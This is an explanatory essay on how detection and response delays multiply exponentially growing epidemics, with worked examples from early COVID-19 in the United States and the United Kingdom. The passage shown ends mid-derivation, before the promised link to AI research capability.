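# Detection delay in epidemics and what it teaches about assessing AI research capability

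## How a delay multiplies when something grows exponentially

Epidemic surveillance is the ongoing collection and analysis of health data to detect outbreaks while health authorities can still act on them. The data include doctors' reports of diagnoses, laboratory results and, in some systems, indirect signs such as pharmacy sales or complaints at emergency rooms. All of these data arrive late. An infected person feels well for several days, then waits before seeing a doctor. A laboratory has to process a sample, and someone has to notice that the figures are unusual. Detection delay is the time between when an outbreak starts growing and when a surveillance system detects it. A disease that passes from person to person keeps spreading during this delay, so the damage depends on how fast it spreads as well as how long the delay lasts.

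### Growth rate, doubling time and reproduction number

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of change is always proportional to its current size. This growth can be slow. Prices that rise by 2% every year grow exponentially, and they take 35 years to double. The Conversation's *Coronavirus cases are growing exponentially* points out that in ordinary speech the word usually just means very fast. An epidemic grows exponentially early on because infected people infect others, so twice as many infected people cause twice as many new infections. The growth stops being exponential once many people are immune or change their habits.

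If an outbreak starts with N₀ infections, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(kt)

where k is the growth rate, the constant proportional rate of increase per day. A k of 0.23 means that the number rises by about 26% from one day to the next. The doubling time T is the time the number takes to reach 2N₀. Setting e^(kT) equal to 2 gives T = ln 2 / k, or roughly 0.69 / k, and the same growth then reads

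N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Public discussion of epidemics focuses on a different figure, the reproduction number R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1, but R alone does not determine how fast. If each infected person infects two others four days after catching the disease, the outbreak doubles every four days; if the gap is eight days, it doubles every eight. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example. An early study estimated an R of 2.2 for COVID-19 from a doubling time of 7.4 days and an assumption, borrowed from the related disease SARS, that people pass the virus on rather late. The same R would also fit an epidemic that doubles every three and a half days, if people pass the virus on sooner. R remains useful for working out how much transmission has to fall (an R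 of 4 calls for a cut of 75%), but Pellis and colleagues argue that the growth rate and the delays are often more informative for working out how soon it has to fall.

Health authorities cannot directly observe incidence, the number of new infections per unit of time. They see only the infections that testing finds, and the share of all infections that testing finds is called ascertainment. Changes in ascertainment distort estimates of growth more than low ascertainment does. If testing finds a steady 10% of infections, the curve of confirmed cases is a tenth as high as the true curve but doubles just as often. If laboratories reach their capacity, the share they find falls, and growth looks slower than it is.

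Fast growth by itself also lowers ascertainment. Tests rarely pick up an infection in its first days, and a fast epidemic consists largely of recent infections. With a doubling time of 3 days, 37% of everyone infected so far caught the disease within the last two days, compared with 5% when the doubling time is 28 days. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (2020) calculates that a single round of mass testing therefore finds a larger share of infections in a slow epidemic than in a fast one.

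### The delay formula

Suppose that D days pass between the start of growth and the moment when a response takes effect. This is the total delay. The outbreak doubles D/T times in those days, so it grows by a factor of

2^(D/T)

An outbreak's growth during a delay depends on the exponent, which is the number of doublings the delay contains. With a doubling time of 3 days, close to what Pellis and colleagues estimated for unchecked spread in Europe in early 2020, a total delay of 14 days contains 4.7 doublings, and 100 infections become roughly 2,500. With a doubling time of 5 days, the same delay contains 2.8 doublings, and 100 infections become roughly 700. With a doubling time of 28 days, it contains half a doubling, and 100 infections become roughly 140.

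Misjudging the doubling time can do as much harm as a delay. If an outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every 3 days, it will reach about 2,500 after two weeks. An official who thinks it doubles every 5 days will expect only about 700.

The formula holds only if k stays constant. If people become more cautious before any official measure, it overstates the effect of a delay. It also describes average growth, so it is a poor guide to the first few infections, when an outbreak can die out by chance. When the delay is uncertain, the expected outbreak is larger than the average delay implies. With a doubling time of 3 days, a delay of 6 days multiplies the outbreak by 4. If the delay is equally likely to be 3 or 9 days, the average delay is still 6 days, but the outbreak is multiplied by 2 or by 8, which averages 5.

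People tend to underestimate exponential growth when they estimate it in their heads, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of American participants in the second half of March 2020, when known US cases were doubling about every three days. In one study, participants guessed the case total for each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

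In the other two studies, the psychologists tried to correct the error. In one, reading three sentences explaining that cases kept doubling every three days made participants' guesses more curved, though still short of the truth. In the other, all participants learned the current number of infections and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half guessed the final number directly. The other half first guessed at four intermediate points, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher. People who knew the doubling time still guessed far too low unless they were prompted to apply it step by step. Support for social distancing also rose in both experiments (p = 0.019 and 0.024). This is moderate evidence about stated opinions, and neither experiment measured what people went on to do.

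Education does not seem to eliminate the bias. Schonger and Sele (2021) found it in a highly educated sample of people who knew about it. Participants vastly underestimated the effect of reducing growth. They did so somewhat less when the question gave doubling times, which is one reason to state delays in doublings.

### The parts of a total delay

In 2004 a working group of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) proposed a common timeline for judging surveillance systems in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues). The timeline runs from exposure to the disease to the start of a public health intervention. The milestones in between include the first symptoms, the sick person's first visit to a pharmacy or clinic, the arrival of the record of that visit at the health department, the automated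 alert and the start of an investigation. Four parts are enough for counting doublings, provided the timeline is extended until the intervention works. The table shows an invented but plausible split of a 14-day delay into these parts, for a disease that doubles every 3 days.

| Part of the total delay | Days | Growth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Start of growth to first signal | 5 | 3.2-fold |
| First signal to confirmation | 3 | 2-fold |
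| Confirmation to decision | 2 | 1.6-fold |
| Decision to effect | 4 | 2.5-fold |
| Total | 14 | 25-fold |

Detection delay is the time up to confirmation, and response delay is the time after it. Each day of either delay multiplies the number of cases by 2^(1/T), where T is the doubling time in days. Here that factor is 1.26, whether a laboratory or a committee loses the day. Only the total number of days matters, so it makes sense to save time wherever that is easiest, which may well be outside the surveillance system.

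Researchers measure detection delay from different starting points. In *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (2026), an outbreak begins in the week when the true share of infected people passes a set level, and detection comes in the first week when the share in a sample passes that same level. If sampling never detects the outbreak, the delay is infinite. Other researchers count from the first infected person, which gives a longer delay for the same outbreak, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable.

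Even when a measure cuts transmission at once, confirmed cases can keep rising, because people infected the week before have yet to fall ill. Pellis and colleagues put the time from infection to detection at 9 days or more in nearly every setting they examined. Nine days is three doublings at the growth rate they measured, so confirmed cases can grow eightfold before anyone can tell whether the measure works. If it proves too weak, finding out whether a stronger one works takes just as long again. The lag is longer for hospitals. In the simulations of *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures*, mild infections peak about 2 days after a perfect intervention, severe ones after about 9 and critical ones after about 15. When the intervention is only 70% effective, the peaks come after roughly 7, 17 and 30 days.

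### What greater sensitivity buys

An obvious way to shorten the detection delay is to build a system that notices smaller outbreaks. Suppose that a system raises an alarm once infections reach some number m, its detection threshold. The outbreak reaches m after

t = T × log₂(m / N₀)

days. Replace m with m/2 and the logarithm falls by exactly 1, so the alarm comes one doubling time sooner. That holds whether the threshold falls from 10,000 to 5,000 or from 20 to 10. A system that is ten times as sensitive gains 3.3 doubling times, which is 10 days for a disease that doubles every 3 days and about three months for one that doubles every 28. The same relation turns up outside epidemiology: *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a study of false alerts in data screening, finds that with yearly doubling a tenfold higher threshold buys only 3.3 more years before false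 alerts become unavoidable.

Data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic follow the rule closely. *The Novel Coronavirus, 2019-nCoV, is Highly Contagious* (2020) uses the arrival of travellers who later tested positive to estimate the growth rate in China and the start date of the outbreak. The calculation depends on the chance that an infected traveller is diagnosed, which was unknown. The estimated start is 18 December 2019 if that chance is 50% and 12 December if it is 10%, with a growth rate of 0.29 per day in both cases. The fivefold difference in the chance of diagnosis therefore moved the date by six days, close to the 5.5 days that the formula gives (2.3 doublings of 2.4 days each).

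Besides giving earlier warning, a system that is ten times as sensitive finds an outbreak at a tenth of the size. Contact tracers, who have to telephone every case, then have a tenth as many calls to make. People who need a fixed number of weeks, to make a vaccine or to empty hospital beds, gain only the 3.3 doubling times of extra warning.

### The price of a low threshold

Lowering the threshold also causes more false alarms, which are alarms that no harmful growth follows. Surveillance data are noisy, and chance alone will cross a lower threshold more often. Suppose a hospital sees an average of 50 patients a day with flu-like symptoms, and the daily counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7. For different numbers of extra patients needed for an alarm, the next table shows how often false alarms would occur and how much warning would be gained if an outbreak's patients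 double every 3 days.

| Extra patients needed for an alarm | One false alarm every | Warning gained |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 years | – |
| 14 | 6 weeks | 1.8 days |
| 10 or 11 | 2 weeks | 3 days |
| 7 | 6 days | 4.8 days |

Halving the threshold from 21 extra patients detects the outbreak only one doubling time earlier and makes false alarms about fifty times as frequent. The exact numbers depend on the bell curve, which real hospital counts follow only loosely, but the small gain in time and the large increase in false alarms don't depend on it.

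False alarms become more frequent as more places run a detection system. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that if each of the roughly 3,000 counties in the United States ran a system that gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, three counties would have a false alarm on an average day. If a real outbreak comes once in ten years and a false alarm every six weeks, there are more than eighty false alarms for each real outbreak. Staff must take time to investigate every alarm, and a health department that has investigated dozens of false ones may react slowly to a real outbreak. A higher alarm threshold saves staff time but delays the response. Buehler and colleagues decline to name a correct threshold, because the right balance depends on the perceived threat and the people available to investigate.

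Better data can make detection faster while also reducing false alarms. Some combinations of symptoms, such as the fever and rash of early smallpox, are so rare that a few cases stand out, though a system tuned to one of them will miss everything else. Better algorithms also help, up to a point. Issues in Science and Technology describes a trial in which four research teams tested their detection methods on 23 months of past records from five metropolitan areas, without knowing where in the records the real outbreaks were. With thresholds that allowed one false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best methods found all eight outbreaks of respiratory illness. Two teams typically detected them on the day an expert panel had marked as the start, and the other two about three days later. These were ordinary seasonal illnesses, so the trial provides little evidence about detecting a new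 disease. An outbreak large enough to trigger an early alarm may also soon be obvious to any doctor. If an outbreak becomes obvious at ten times the size at which it is barely detectable, the interval between the two is again 3.3 doublings.

### An estimate from Xi'an

In December 2021 the Delta variant of COVID-19 began to spread in Xi'an, a Chinese city of about 13 million people. *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Lv, Zhang and Jin, 2026, preprint) models the time between the arrival of the first infected person and the first detected case. Nobody was screening the population for this outbreak beforehand, so detection depended on someone falling ill, going to a doctor and testing positive. In the model, each person with symptoms had a 28% chance of being detected this way. On average, the modelled virus spread undetected for 6.6 days, by which time about 39 people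 were infected. Of these, 28 were not yet infectious, 7 were infectious without symptoms and only 4 were ill.

Lv and colleagues also estimated how mass testing would have changed the undetected period. Without medical diagnosis, testing everyone twice a day would have cut it to 2.9 days, while testing once a week would have left it at 7.5 days. Fourteen times as much testing would therefore have shortened it by less than five days. Adding screening every two weeks or less often to ordinary medical diagnosis would have made almost no difference.

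These figures come from a model, and 6.6 days may be too short. Growth from one infection to 39 in that time means 5.3 doublings, or one every 1.25 days, more than twice as fast as the European epidemics of early 2020. Lv and colleagues had no data from before detection. They fitted the transmission rate to cases reported afterwards, when the city was testing heavily, and assumed that the virus had spread at the same rate before detection. If the outbreak was already larger than in the model when the first case was detected, the fitted rate would be too high. At a doubling time of 3 days, an outbreak needs about 16 days to reach 39 infections.

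## Undetected spread in the United States, January to March 2020

On 15 January 2020 a traveller from Wuhan arrived in Washington State. Four days later the traveller went to a clinic in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, and on 20 January became the first confirmed COVID-19 case in the United States. Health officials traced the patient's contacts and found no other infections. On 28 February a teenager in the same county, who had not travelled, tested positive. Before the teenager's diagnosis, the United States had reported about 60 cases, and only the first patient's was in Washington State.

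*Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020) later estimated from virus genomes that the virus had been spreading around Seattle for three to six weeks by then. Its central estimate for the start is 2 February, which makes the detection delay 26 days. It also estimated that infections doubled every 3.4 days. At that rate, infections would have doubled 7.6 times during the delay, enough to turn one infection into about 200.

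### Who could get a test

Until 27 February, the CDC advised doctors to prioritise testing for people who had come from an affected area or had been in contact with a known case. Until 24 February, only travel to China counted. Such criteria can detect imported cases. But once a traveller had infected someone in Seattle, that person and anyone they infected met the criteria only if officials already knew about the chain. The criteria lengthened the first part of the delay, from the start of growth to the first signal, and were in force for 25 of the 26 days of hidden spread.

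Health departments also had syndromic surveillance, which counts symptoms at clinics and emergency rooms and needs no test for the particular virus, but it missed the outbreak too. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*, a CDC account of February to April 2020, attributes this to the flu season, when influenza filled the clinics and a few hundred extra patients with a cough made no detectable difference. Santa Clara County in California is an example of how many cases could go unnoticed. The county confirmed its first community case on 27 February and then tested patients at four urgent care centres from 5 to 14 March. About 8% of those with respiratory symptoms had COVID-19.

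### The faulty test kits

A test for a new virus needs short pieces of DNA that bind to the virus's genetic material. The CDC could start making them once China published the genome on 10 January. By about 7 February it had sent kits to 110 state and local public health laboratories. Each laboratory had to check that the kit worked before using it on patients, and within days some reported that it did not. The CDC sent out a working kit by 28 February.

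*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, describes how this happened. The task went to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and no written procedures for making test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The laboratory needed viral material to check the kit against, but outside manufacturers could not supply any for at least two weeks. A CDC laboratory therefore made the viral material and the kit's ingredients at the same time and in the same space, which it would normally avoid because one can contaminate the other. Staff worked from about four different versions of the quality control procedures, and kits left the building before quality control was complete. In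 December 2021 CDC scientists concluded that contamination during manufacture had caused false positive results, and that a design flaw might have caused others.

Nobody has established that the shared space was the source of the contamination, but if it was, a shortcut that saved at least two weeks caused a three-week delay. Accounts also conflict over what officials knew. The CDC's analysis, as reported by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that staff noticed the discrepancy in quality testing only after the kits had shipped. KQED's *CDC Report* describes an internal CDC review, obtained by NPR, which found that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it out anyway. On the first account, the delay came from poor controls, while on the second, officials could have held the kits back and started on the repair sooner.

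The failure lengthened the second part of the delay, from first signal to confirmation, by up to 21 days. The effect varied between laboratories, because those that could verify the first kit began using it at once.

### The limits on other laboratories

Before any public health laboratory had verified the kit, only one laboratory in the country, a certified one at the CDC, could test patients' samples. This lasted 18 days, from the first diagnosis until about 7 February, and only the last five of those days fell within the hidden spread in Seattle. After that, states whose laboratories could not get the kit to work still depended on the CDC. The kits needed an emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests.

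The rules also delayed a project that could have found the outbreak sooner. The Seattle Flu Study had a laboratory and thousands of nose swabs from people with respiratory illness, some left over from hospital tests and some from volunteers in the community. But the FDA took a long time to approve testing the stored swabs for the new virus. Worobey, Pekar and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America*, call for an assessment of the effects of those delays but do not estimate how many days were lost.

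Researchers later tested the 5,270 swabs that the study had collected between 1 January and 20 February, and all were negative. The first positive swab was collected on 21 February, a week before the teenager's diagnosis, so testing every swab immediately would have gained at most about seven days.

The table compares the obstacles by how much of the 26 days each one covered.

| Obstacle | Part of the delay | Days of hidden spread covered |
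|---|---|---|
| Tests only for travellers and known contacts | Start of growth to first signal | 25 |
| No prompt testing of the Flu Study's swabs | Start of growth to first signal | 7 |
| Only the CDC's laboratory can test | First signal to confirmation | 5 |
| Some laboratories cannot use the first kits | First signal to confirmation | 21 |

These figures cannot be added together because the obstacles overlapped, so removing only one would have gained less than the table suggests. A perfect kit on 7 February would have done little for a patient in Seattle who did not meet the testing criteria, and wider criteria would have sent more samples to laboratories without a working kit.

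### What the virus genomes revealed

The virus's genome gains about one mutation every 15 days, and viruses in the same chain of transmission share mutations. Bedford and colleagues compared 455 genomes collected in Washington State up to 15 March. Of these, 384 (84%) fell into one closely related group, so most early cases descended from a single arrival. Variation within a group indicates its age, and its branching pattern indicates how fast it grew. The researchers estimated that the common ancestor of this group dated from between 22 January and 10 February and that the group's doubling time was 2.6 to 4.6 days (both 95% intervals).

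The Flu Study's swabs provide a rough check on the growth estimate. Bedford and colleagues estimated that on 1 March about 1.1% of people with an acute respiratory illness carried the virus, equivalent to 0.05% of the population. That is about 2,000 infections in a metropolitan area of some four million people. Growth from one infection on 2 February would give only about 300 infections by 1 March if the doubling time was 3.4 days, but about 1,700 if it was 2.6 days. The swab and growth estimates are compatible, but only because a difference of less than a day in the doubling time changes the result almost sixfold after four weeks.

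Researchers disagreed about who had started the outbreak. On 29 February the Seattle team reported that the virus from the newly found case closely resembled the first patient's, and suggested that it might have been spreading since mid-January. If so, the contact tracers had missed an infection and the detection delay was 44 days.

Worobey and colleagues used simulations to test whether the first patient was the source of the Washington group. They simulated 1,000 outbreaks that began with the first patient's virus on 15 January, and drew 294 genomes from each. In 95.5% of the simulations, the sample included at least one virus one mutation away from the first patient's. The real sample had none, since every virus in the Washington group carried two further mutations. No simulated outbreak produced a family tree like the real one. A later collection of about 1,000 genomes did include a virus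 without the two mutations, but larger simulated samples still made the first patient an unlikely source (p = 0.010).

Some genomes from British Columbia, just across the Canadian border, carried only one of the two mutations, so they seemed to be an intermediate stage. Bedford and colleagues took them as a sign that the outbreak might have begun with a separate arrival, perhaps in British Columbia. Worobey and colleagues argue that these genomes contain a sequencing error, because several of them share other mutations with local viruses that carry both of the original two.

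The two groups disagree less than the dispute suggests. Bedford and colleagues consider descent from the first patient's virus the simplest explanation of the family tree, but allow that a closely related virus may have arrived separately. Worobey and colleagues date that separate arrival to about 1 February, one day from Bedford's central estimate for the common ancestor. *Charting the spatial dynamics of early SARS-CoV-2 transmission in Washington state*, a later study, also treats a separate introduction from China as likely.

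A separate introduction leaves the detection delay at about four weeks but changes its explanation. Follow-up of the first patient probably worked, and the virus came in with someone nobody was following. On 2 February the United States stopped admitting non-residents from China. About 40,000 US residents still returned from there, and Worobey and colleagues cite reports that officials screened them only cursorily.

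### How few infections testing found

Genomes date only the outbreaks that researchers sampled. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021) estimates the spread across the whole United States by simulating the world's population. The simulation divides the world into more than 3,200 areas around airports and other transport hubs, and moves people between them according to flight and commuting data. Davis and colleagues ran 200,000 simulated epidemics and kept those that matched the cases known to have travelled out of China by 21 January. They also required that Italy be the first European country with sustained spread, as the evidence suggests it was.

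They dated the start of local transmission in each state to the first day with at least 10 new infections, a level at which an outbreak is very unlikely to die out by chance. California reached that level by the week of 19 January and New York by the week of 2 February, although the range for each state covers several weeks. Doubling or halving the threshold moves the dates by three to five days, about one doubling time, as the delay formula predicts.

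The simulation's date for New York is hard to reconcile with the genomes. It has the city reaching ten infections a day about a week before 12 February, but Worobey and colleagues estimate that the virus behind the city's largest cluster arrived around 12 February, with a range of 3 to 22 February. The earliest blood samples with antibodies come from the week of 17 February. Smaller clusters that nobody sampled may account for part of the gap, or the simulation may start New York's epidemic too early. The start of spread there is uncertain by at least a week or two, so at these growth rates, estimates of how many people had the virus by the end of February could differ severalfold.

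Davis and colleagues then compared the simulated infections with the cases that states had reported. They estimated that by 8 March testing in the United States had found 9 of every 1,000 infections, with a 90% interval of 1 to 35. By 14 March it had found 17 (2 to 55). The estimates for Europe were 35 by 8 March and 77 by 14 March. The intervals are wide, and the model depends on assumptions about how long people stay infectious and how many have no symptoms. But even at the upper ends of the intervals, testing in the United States would have missed more than nine infections in ten.

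Testing found so few infections that the reported count was misleading in several ways, most obviously in size. A detection rate of 9 in 1,000 means there were about 110 infections for each reported case, though the interval around that rate allows for anywhere from about 30 to 1,000. With a range that wide, even an official who knew that testing missed most infections could not have corrected the count.

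The share of infections that were reported also nearly doubled in six days, from 9 in 1,000, as laboratories gained capacity. If it had stayed constant, reported cases would have grown at the same rate as infections. If infections were doubling every 3.4 days, they would have grown 3.4-fold in those six days, while reported cases grew about 6.4-fold, as if the epidemic were doubling every 2.2 days.

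Reported cases also lag behind infections. Pellis and colleagues found a lag of at least nine days, in which an epidemic growing at Washington's rate would double at least 2.6 times. Even perfect testing of people with symptoms would therefore have shown an epidemic at most about a sixth of its actual size.

Deaths are another way to estimate the number of infections, but they come even later. Washington State had 2,580 confirmed cases and 132 deaths on 25 March. If between 0.4% and 2% of infected people die, as Davis and colleagues assume, 132 deaths imply between 6,600 and 33,000 infections, most of which must have happened weeks before.

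### What one week earlier would have changed

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated how many deaths the delay caused. Their model treats US counties as separate populations linked by travel. They fitted it to each county's reported infections and deaths, using data on people's movements, to estimate the transmission rate in each place and how much it fell once people began to keep their distance. Then they simulated the spring again with the same fall in transmission at an earlier date.

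In a simulation in the May 2020 preprint, starting the measures one week earlier averted 62% of the infections reported by early May (95% interval 55% to 68%) and 55% of the reported deaths (46% to 62%). The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), a group at the University of Washington, gives these figures for measures "1-2 weeks earlier" in a summary under the same title, but they come from the one-week simulation.

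If starting the measures a week earlier would have left 38% of infections, the delay formula gives growth of 2.6-fold a week, or a doubling time of five days. At the 3.4-day doubling time that Bedford and colleagues found for Washington, starting a week earlier would have averted about 76%. The national figure of 62% is lower, plausibly because it averages over counties where the virus spread more slowly and because the growth rate was already falling when the measures began. With a five-day doubling time, starting two weeks earlier would have left 38% of 38%, or about 14% of infections. The second week would have averted fewer infections than the first, 24% of the original total against 62%, because fewer were left to avert.

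These counterfactual estimates have several weaknesses. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the preprint combines all the measures, so it cannot show whether closing schools or staying at home mattered more, and that its results apply largely to densely populated metropolitan areas. The percentages are for reported infections, and with fewer infections, the same number of tests might have found a larger share of them. The simulation also assumes that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when fewer of them knew anyone who was ill. Some people reduced their contacts without any order, so it is hard to attribute the whole fall in transmission to official measures.

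The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. Any model in which infections grow quickly until something stops them will show a large gain from stopping them a week sooner. Davis and colleagues also estimated that states and countries that had reported fewer cases by the date of their lockdown had fewer infections by 4 July. This is a correlation, and places differ in many other ways, but it does not depend on Pei's counterfactual.

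### Earlier detection or an earlier decision

The Seattle swabs give some idea of how much sooner better testing could have detected the outbreak. Testing them as they came in would have revealed it about a week earlier, when it was about a quarter of the size. Collecting ten times as many swabs would have revealed it roughly another 11 days earlier on average, although with only a handful of infections in the region, detection would have depended on chance. Nationally, Davis and colleagues simulated testing people regardless of travel history and found that the epidemic progressed considerably more slowly.

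Testing could not by itself shorten the delay between detection and response. Seattle's outbreak became known on 28 February, and the White House issued its national guidelines 17 days later, on 16 March. At Washington's growth rate, infections would double five times in 17 days, a 32-fold increase. A country with perfect tests and the same 17-day delay would have had the same increase, but starting from fewer infections. Pei and colleagues estimated the effect of the same measures starting a week earlier, whatever prompted them.

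The two delays interact, because officials who see few cases have little reason to impose disruptive measures. Officials in Washington State nonetheless acted on limited evidence. The genome that the Seattle team shared on 29 February came from one patient, but it resembled the virus from the state's first known patient six weeks earlier, which suggested that many more people were infected. Worobey and colleagues credit this finding with a decisive role in the state's early social distancing, and they contrast Washington with New York, which acted later and had a far worse spring. The contrast is only weak evidence that acting earlier made the difference, since New York is denser and the virus arrived there repeatedly from Europe. Their analysis also suggests that the inference behind Washington's decision was partly wrong, because the outbreak probably did not begin with the first known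 patient and may have been smaller than officials feared.

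## The United Kingdom's misjudged growth rate in March 2020

By 10 March 2020 the British government's scientific advisers knew that COVID-19 was spreading in the country and estimated that there were 5,000 to 10,000 cases. They misjudged how far the epidemic had progressed and how fast it was growing. The government ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

### The official doubling time and its rivals

The advisers met as the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which drew on a subgroup of modellers called SPI-M-O. On 18 March SAGE agreed that a doubling time of 5 to 7 days was still a reasonable assumption (*SAGE 17 minutes*, 2020). Peston (2020) reported in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak* that the government's first forecasts had used 5 days. Pellis and colleagues note that these figures matched the early published estimates, which came mostly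 from Chinese data.

At the same meeting, SAGE judged that the UK was two to four weeks behind Italy, with cases growing at about the same rate. Italy's confirmed cases had doubled in just over 3 days in late February, before restrictions slowed them. The comparison therefore implied a doubling time of about 3 days for the UK, roughly half the official estimate.

A faster estimate had been available since early February, when the traveller-based study *The Novel Coronavirus, 2019-nCoV, is Highly Contagious* put growth in Wuhan at 0.29 per day, or one doubling every 2.4 days (95% interval 0.21 to 0.37 per day, or 1.9 to 3.3 days). Earlier studies had put it at 0.1 per day, or one doubling every 6 to 7 days. The researchers attributed the slower figures to under-reporting in Wuhan and the small number of international travellers. As a check, they fitted a separate model to daily case counts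 outside Wuhan's province and got 0.30 per day. After 30 January, with restrictions in force across China, growth outside the province fell to 0.14 per day, or one doubling every 5 days. The lower end of the British range thus matched the Chinese epidemic after restrictions had slowed it.

The advisers had some grounds for caution. The study was a preprint, it implied an R of 4.7 to 6.6 when most official sources gave 2 to 3, and its researchers said that the speed of spread in other countries was not yet known. But experts were already taking fast growth seriously. Neil Ferguson, an Imperial College London epidemiologist who sat on SAGE, had told another advisory group on 28 January that Chinese case numbers seemed to double every three to four days. His *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) also describes the model behind Imperial's Report 9, which his team published on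 16 March. That model, SAGE's best known, assumed doubling times of 3.8 to 5 days, which meant faster growth than the figure SAGE endorsed two days later.

Other groups' estimates that week varied widely. On 19 March, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *Nowcasting ICU Demand in England* (2020) estimated 7 days (interval 4 to 40). A day later, Jewell, Read and Rowlingson's *UK Covid-19 LAD/Age model* (2020) estimated 4.4 days (interval 4.3 to 4.6). The first interval is almost too wide to guide a decision, and the second is implausibly narrow given how much the groups disagreed.

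### When advice and policy changed

The revision came on 20 March, when SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) put the doubling time of intensive care cases at 3 to 5 days. On 23 March SAGE settled on 3 to 4 days, according to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020). The table lists the estimates alongside the government's actions.

| Date in March 2020 | Doubling time | Government action |
|---|---|---|
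| 16 | 3.8 to 5 days (Imperial's model) | Advice to isolate when ill, quarantine households and keep a distance |
| 18 | 5 to 7 days (SAGE) | Announcement that English schools will close |
| 20 | 3 to 5 days (SPI-M-O) | Closure of pubs and restaurants |
| 23 | 3 to 4 days (SAGE) | Lockdown |

The government began to act before its advisers had revised the doubling time. On 13 March SAGE concluded that the country had more cases than SAGE had thought, because data reached the modellers 5 to 7 days late (*SAGE 15 minutes*, 2020). According to Ferguson, the advice became tougher on 16 March because the government now accepted that the epidemic would overwhelm hospitals if it was only slowed, and because early intensive care data suggested that the epidemic was well ahead of expectations. The new doubling time influenced the measures of 20 and 23 March.

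Patrick Vallance, who chaired SAGE, gave a different date. He testified in 2020 that SAGE had called for the remaining measures as soon as possible when its modellers saw a 3-day doubling time, "in the middle of March". The blog post *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (julesandjames, 2023) disputes this, and the minutes of 18 March are hard to reconcile with his account. The date matters for judging the response, because the lockdown followed within about one doubling if the advisers recognised the faster growth on 20 March, whereas infections had time to double about twice if they recognised it a week before the lockdown.

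The revision was late partly because of how SAGE and SPI-M-O reached agreement. Ferguson said in a further statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that they required comparable estimates from several independent groups, which sometimes delayed the confirmation of important results. At the SPI-M-O meeting of 20 March, both Pellis's group and Public Health England presented estimates of a 3-day doubling time, and SAGE quickly changed its figure. Requiring agreement guards against one group's mistake, but it lengthens the total delay. The new figure also took time to reach the rest of government. A dashboard from about the time of the lockdown, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), still gave 5 to 7 days and marked it as accurate on 18 March.

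### How Pellis and colleagues estimated growth

When cases grow exponentially, their logarithm rises in a straight line whose slope is the growth rate k. Pellis and colleagues took daily confirmed cases from the five worst-affected European countries and fitted a smooth curve to the logarithm, so that k could change over time. They also adjusted for differences in reporting between days of the week. In early March the doubling times were between 2 and 3.5 days, and they lengthened as countries restricted contact. They repeated the analysis with Italian data on hospital beds, intensive care beds and deaths. Hospital and intensive care numbers grew about as fast as confirmed cases, and deaths grew faster.

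Pellis and colleagues next fitted a straight line for each European country with more than 1,000 cases, using the nine days after its 20th case. The doubling times ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days, with an average just under 3. The window had to be short because restrictions soon slowed growth, but they acknowledge that short windows make estimates unstable. Ferguson thinks a reliable doubling time needs at least two weeks of data.

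All of this depends on reported cases, whose growth easily looks too slow because laboratories cannot keep up with infections. Growth looks too fast only if testing finds a rising share of infections day after day. That share would have to rise 2.3-fold within nine days to make an epidemic that doubles every five days look as if it doubles every three. Pellis and colleagues thought such a rise was unlikely to last more than a few days or to happen in many countries at once.

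In Britain, however, testing did expand that fast. Laboratories ran an average of 1,956 tests a day in the week of 2 March and 5,255 a day the following week. Reported cases rose from 319 on 9 March to 1,543 on 16 March, a doubling time of 3.1 days, but Ferguson argues that the extra testing exaggerated this growth. He prefers hospital data, in which new COVID-19 patients in England doubled every 3.7 days between 16 and 22 March. From that week to the next, the doubling time was 4.2 days, though the measures of 16 March may already have slowed growth by then. His retrospective estimate of the doubling time in mid-March is 3.7 to 4.2 days. The 3-day figure was therefore probably somewhat too short for Britain, but it was closer than the 5 to 7 days that SAGE had used.

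### How they corrected the delay

From 13 March, Britain told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. The delay between infection and confirmation therefore included the time from infection to symptoms, the time from symptoms to hospital, and the time to get a test result.

Simply averaging the delays in the records gives too low a figure. Someone who fell ill three days before the records end appears in them only if they reached hospital within three days, and slower patients are missing. In a fast epidemic most patients fell ill recently, so the bias is large. In the preprint of March 2020, Pellis and colleagues corrected it by dividing the probability of each observed delay by the probability that the patient could have appeared in the records at all. If o is the date of first symptoms, h the date of admission and E the last day of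 the records, each patient contributes

f(h − o) / F(E − o)

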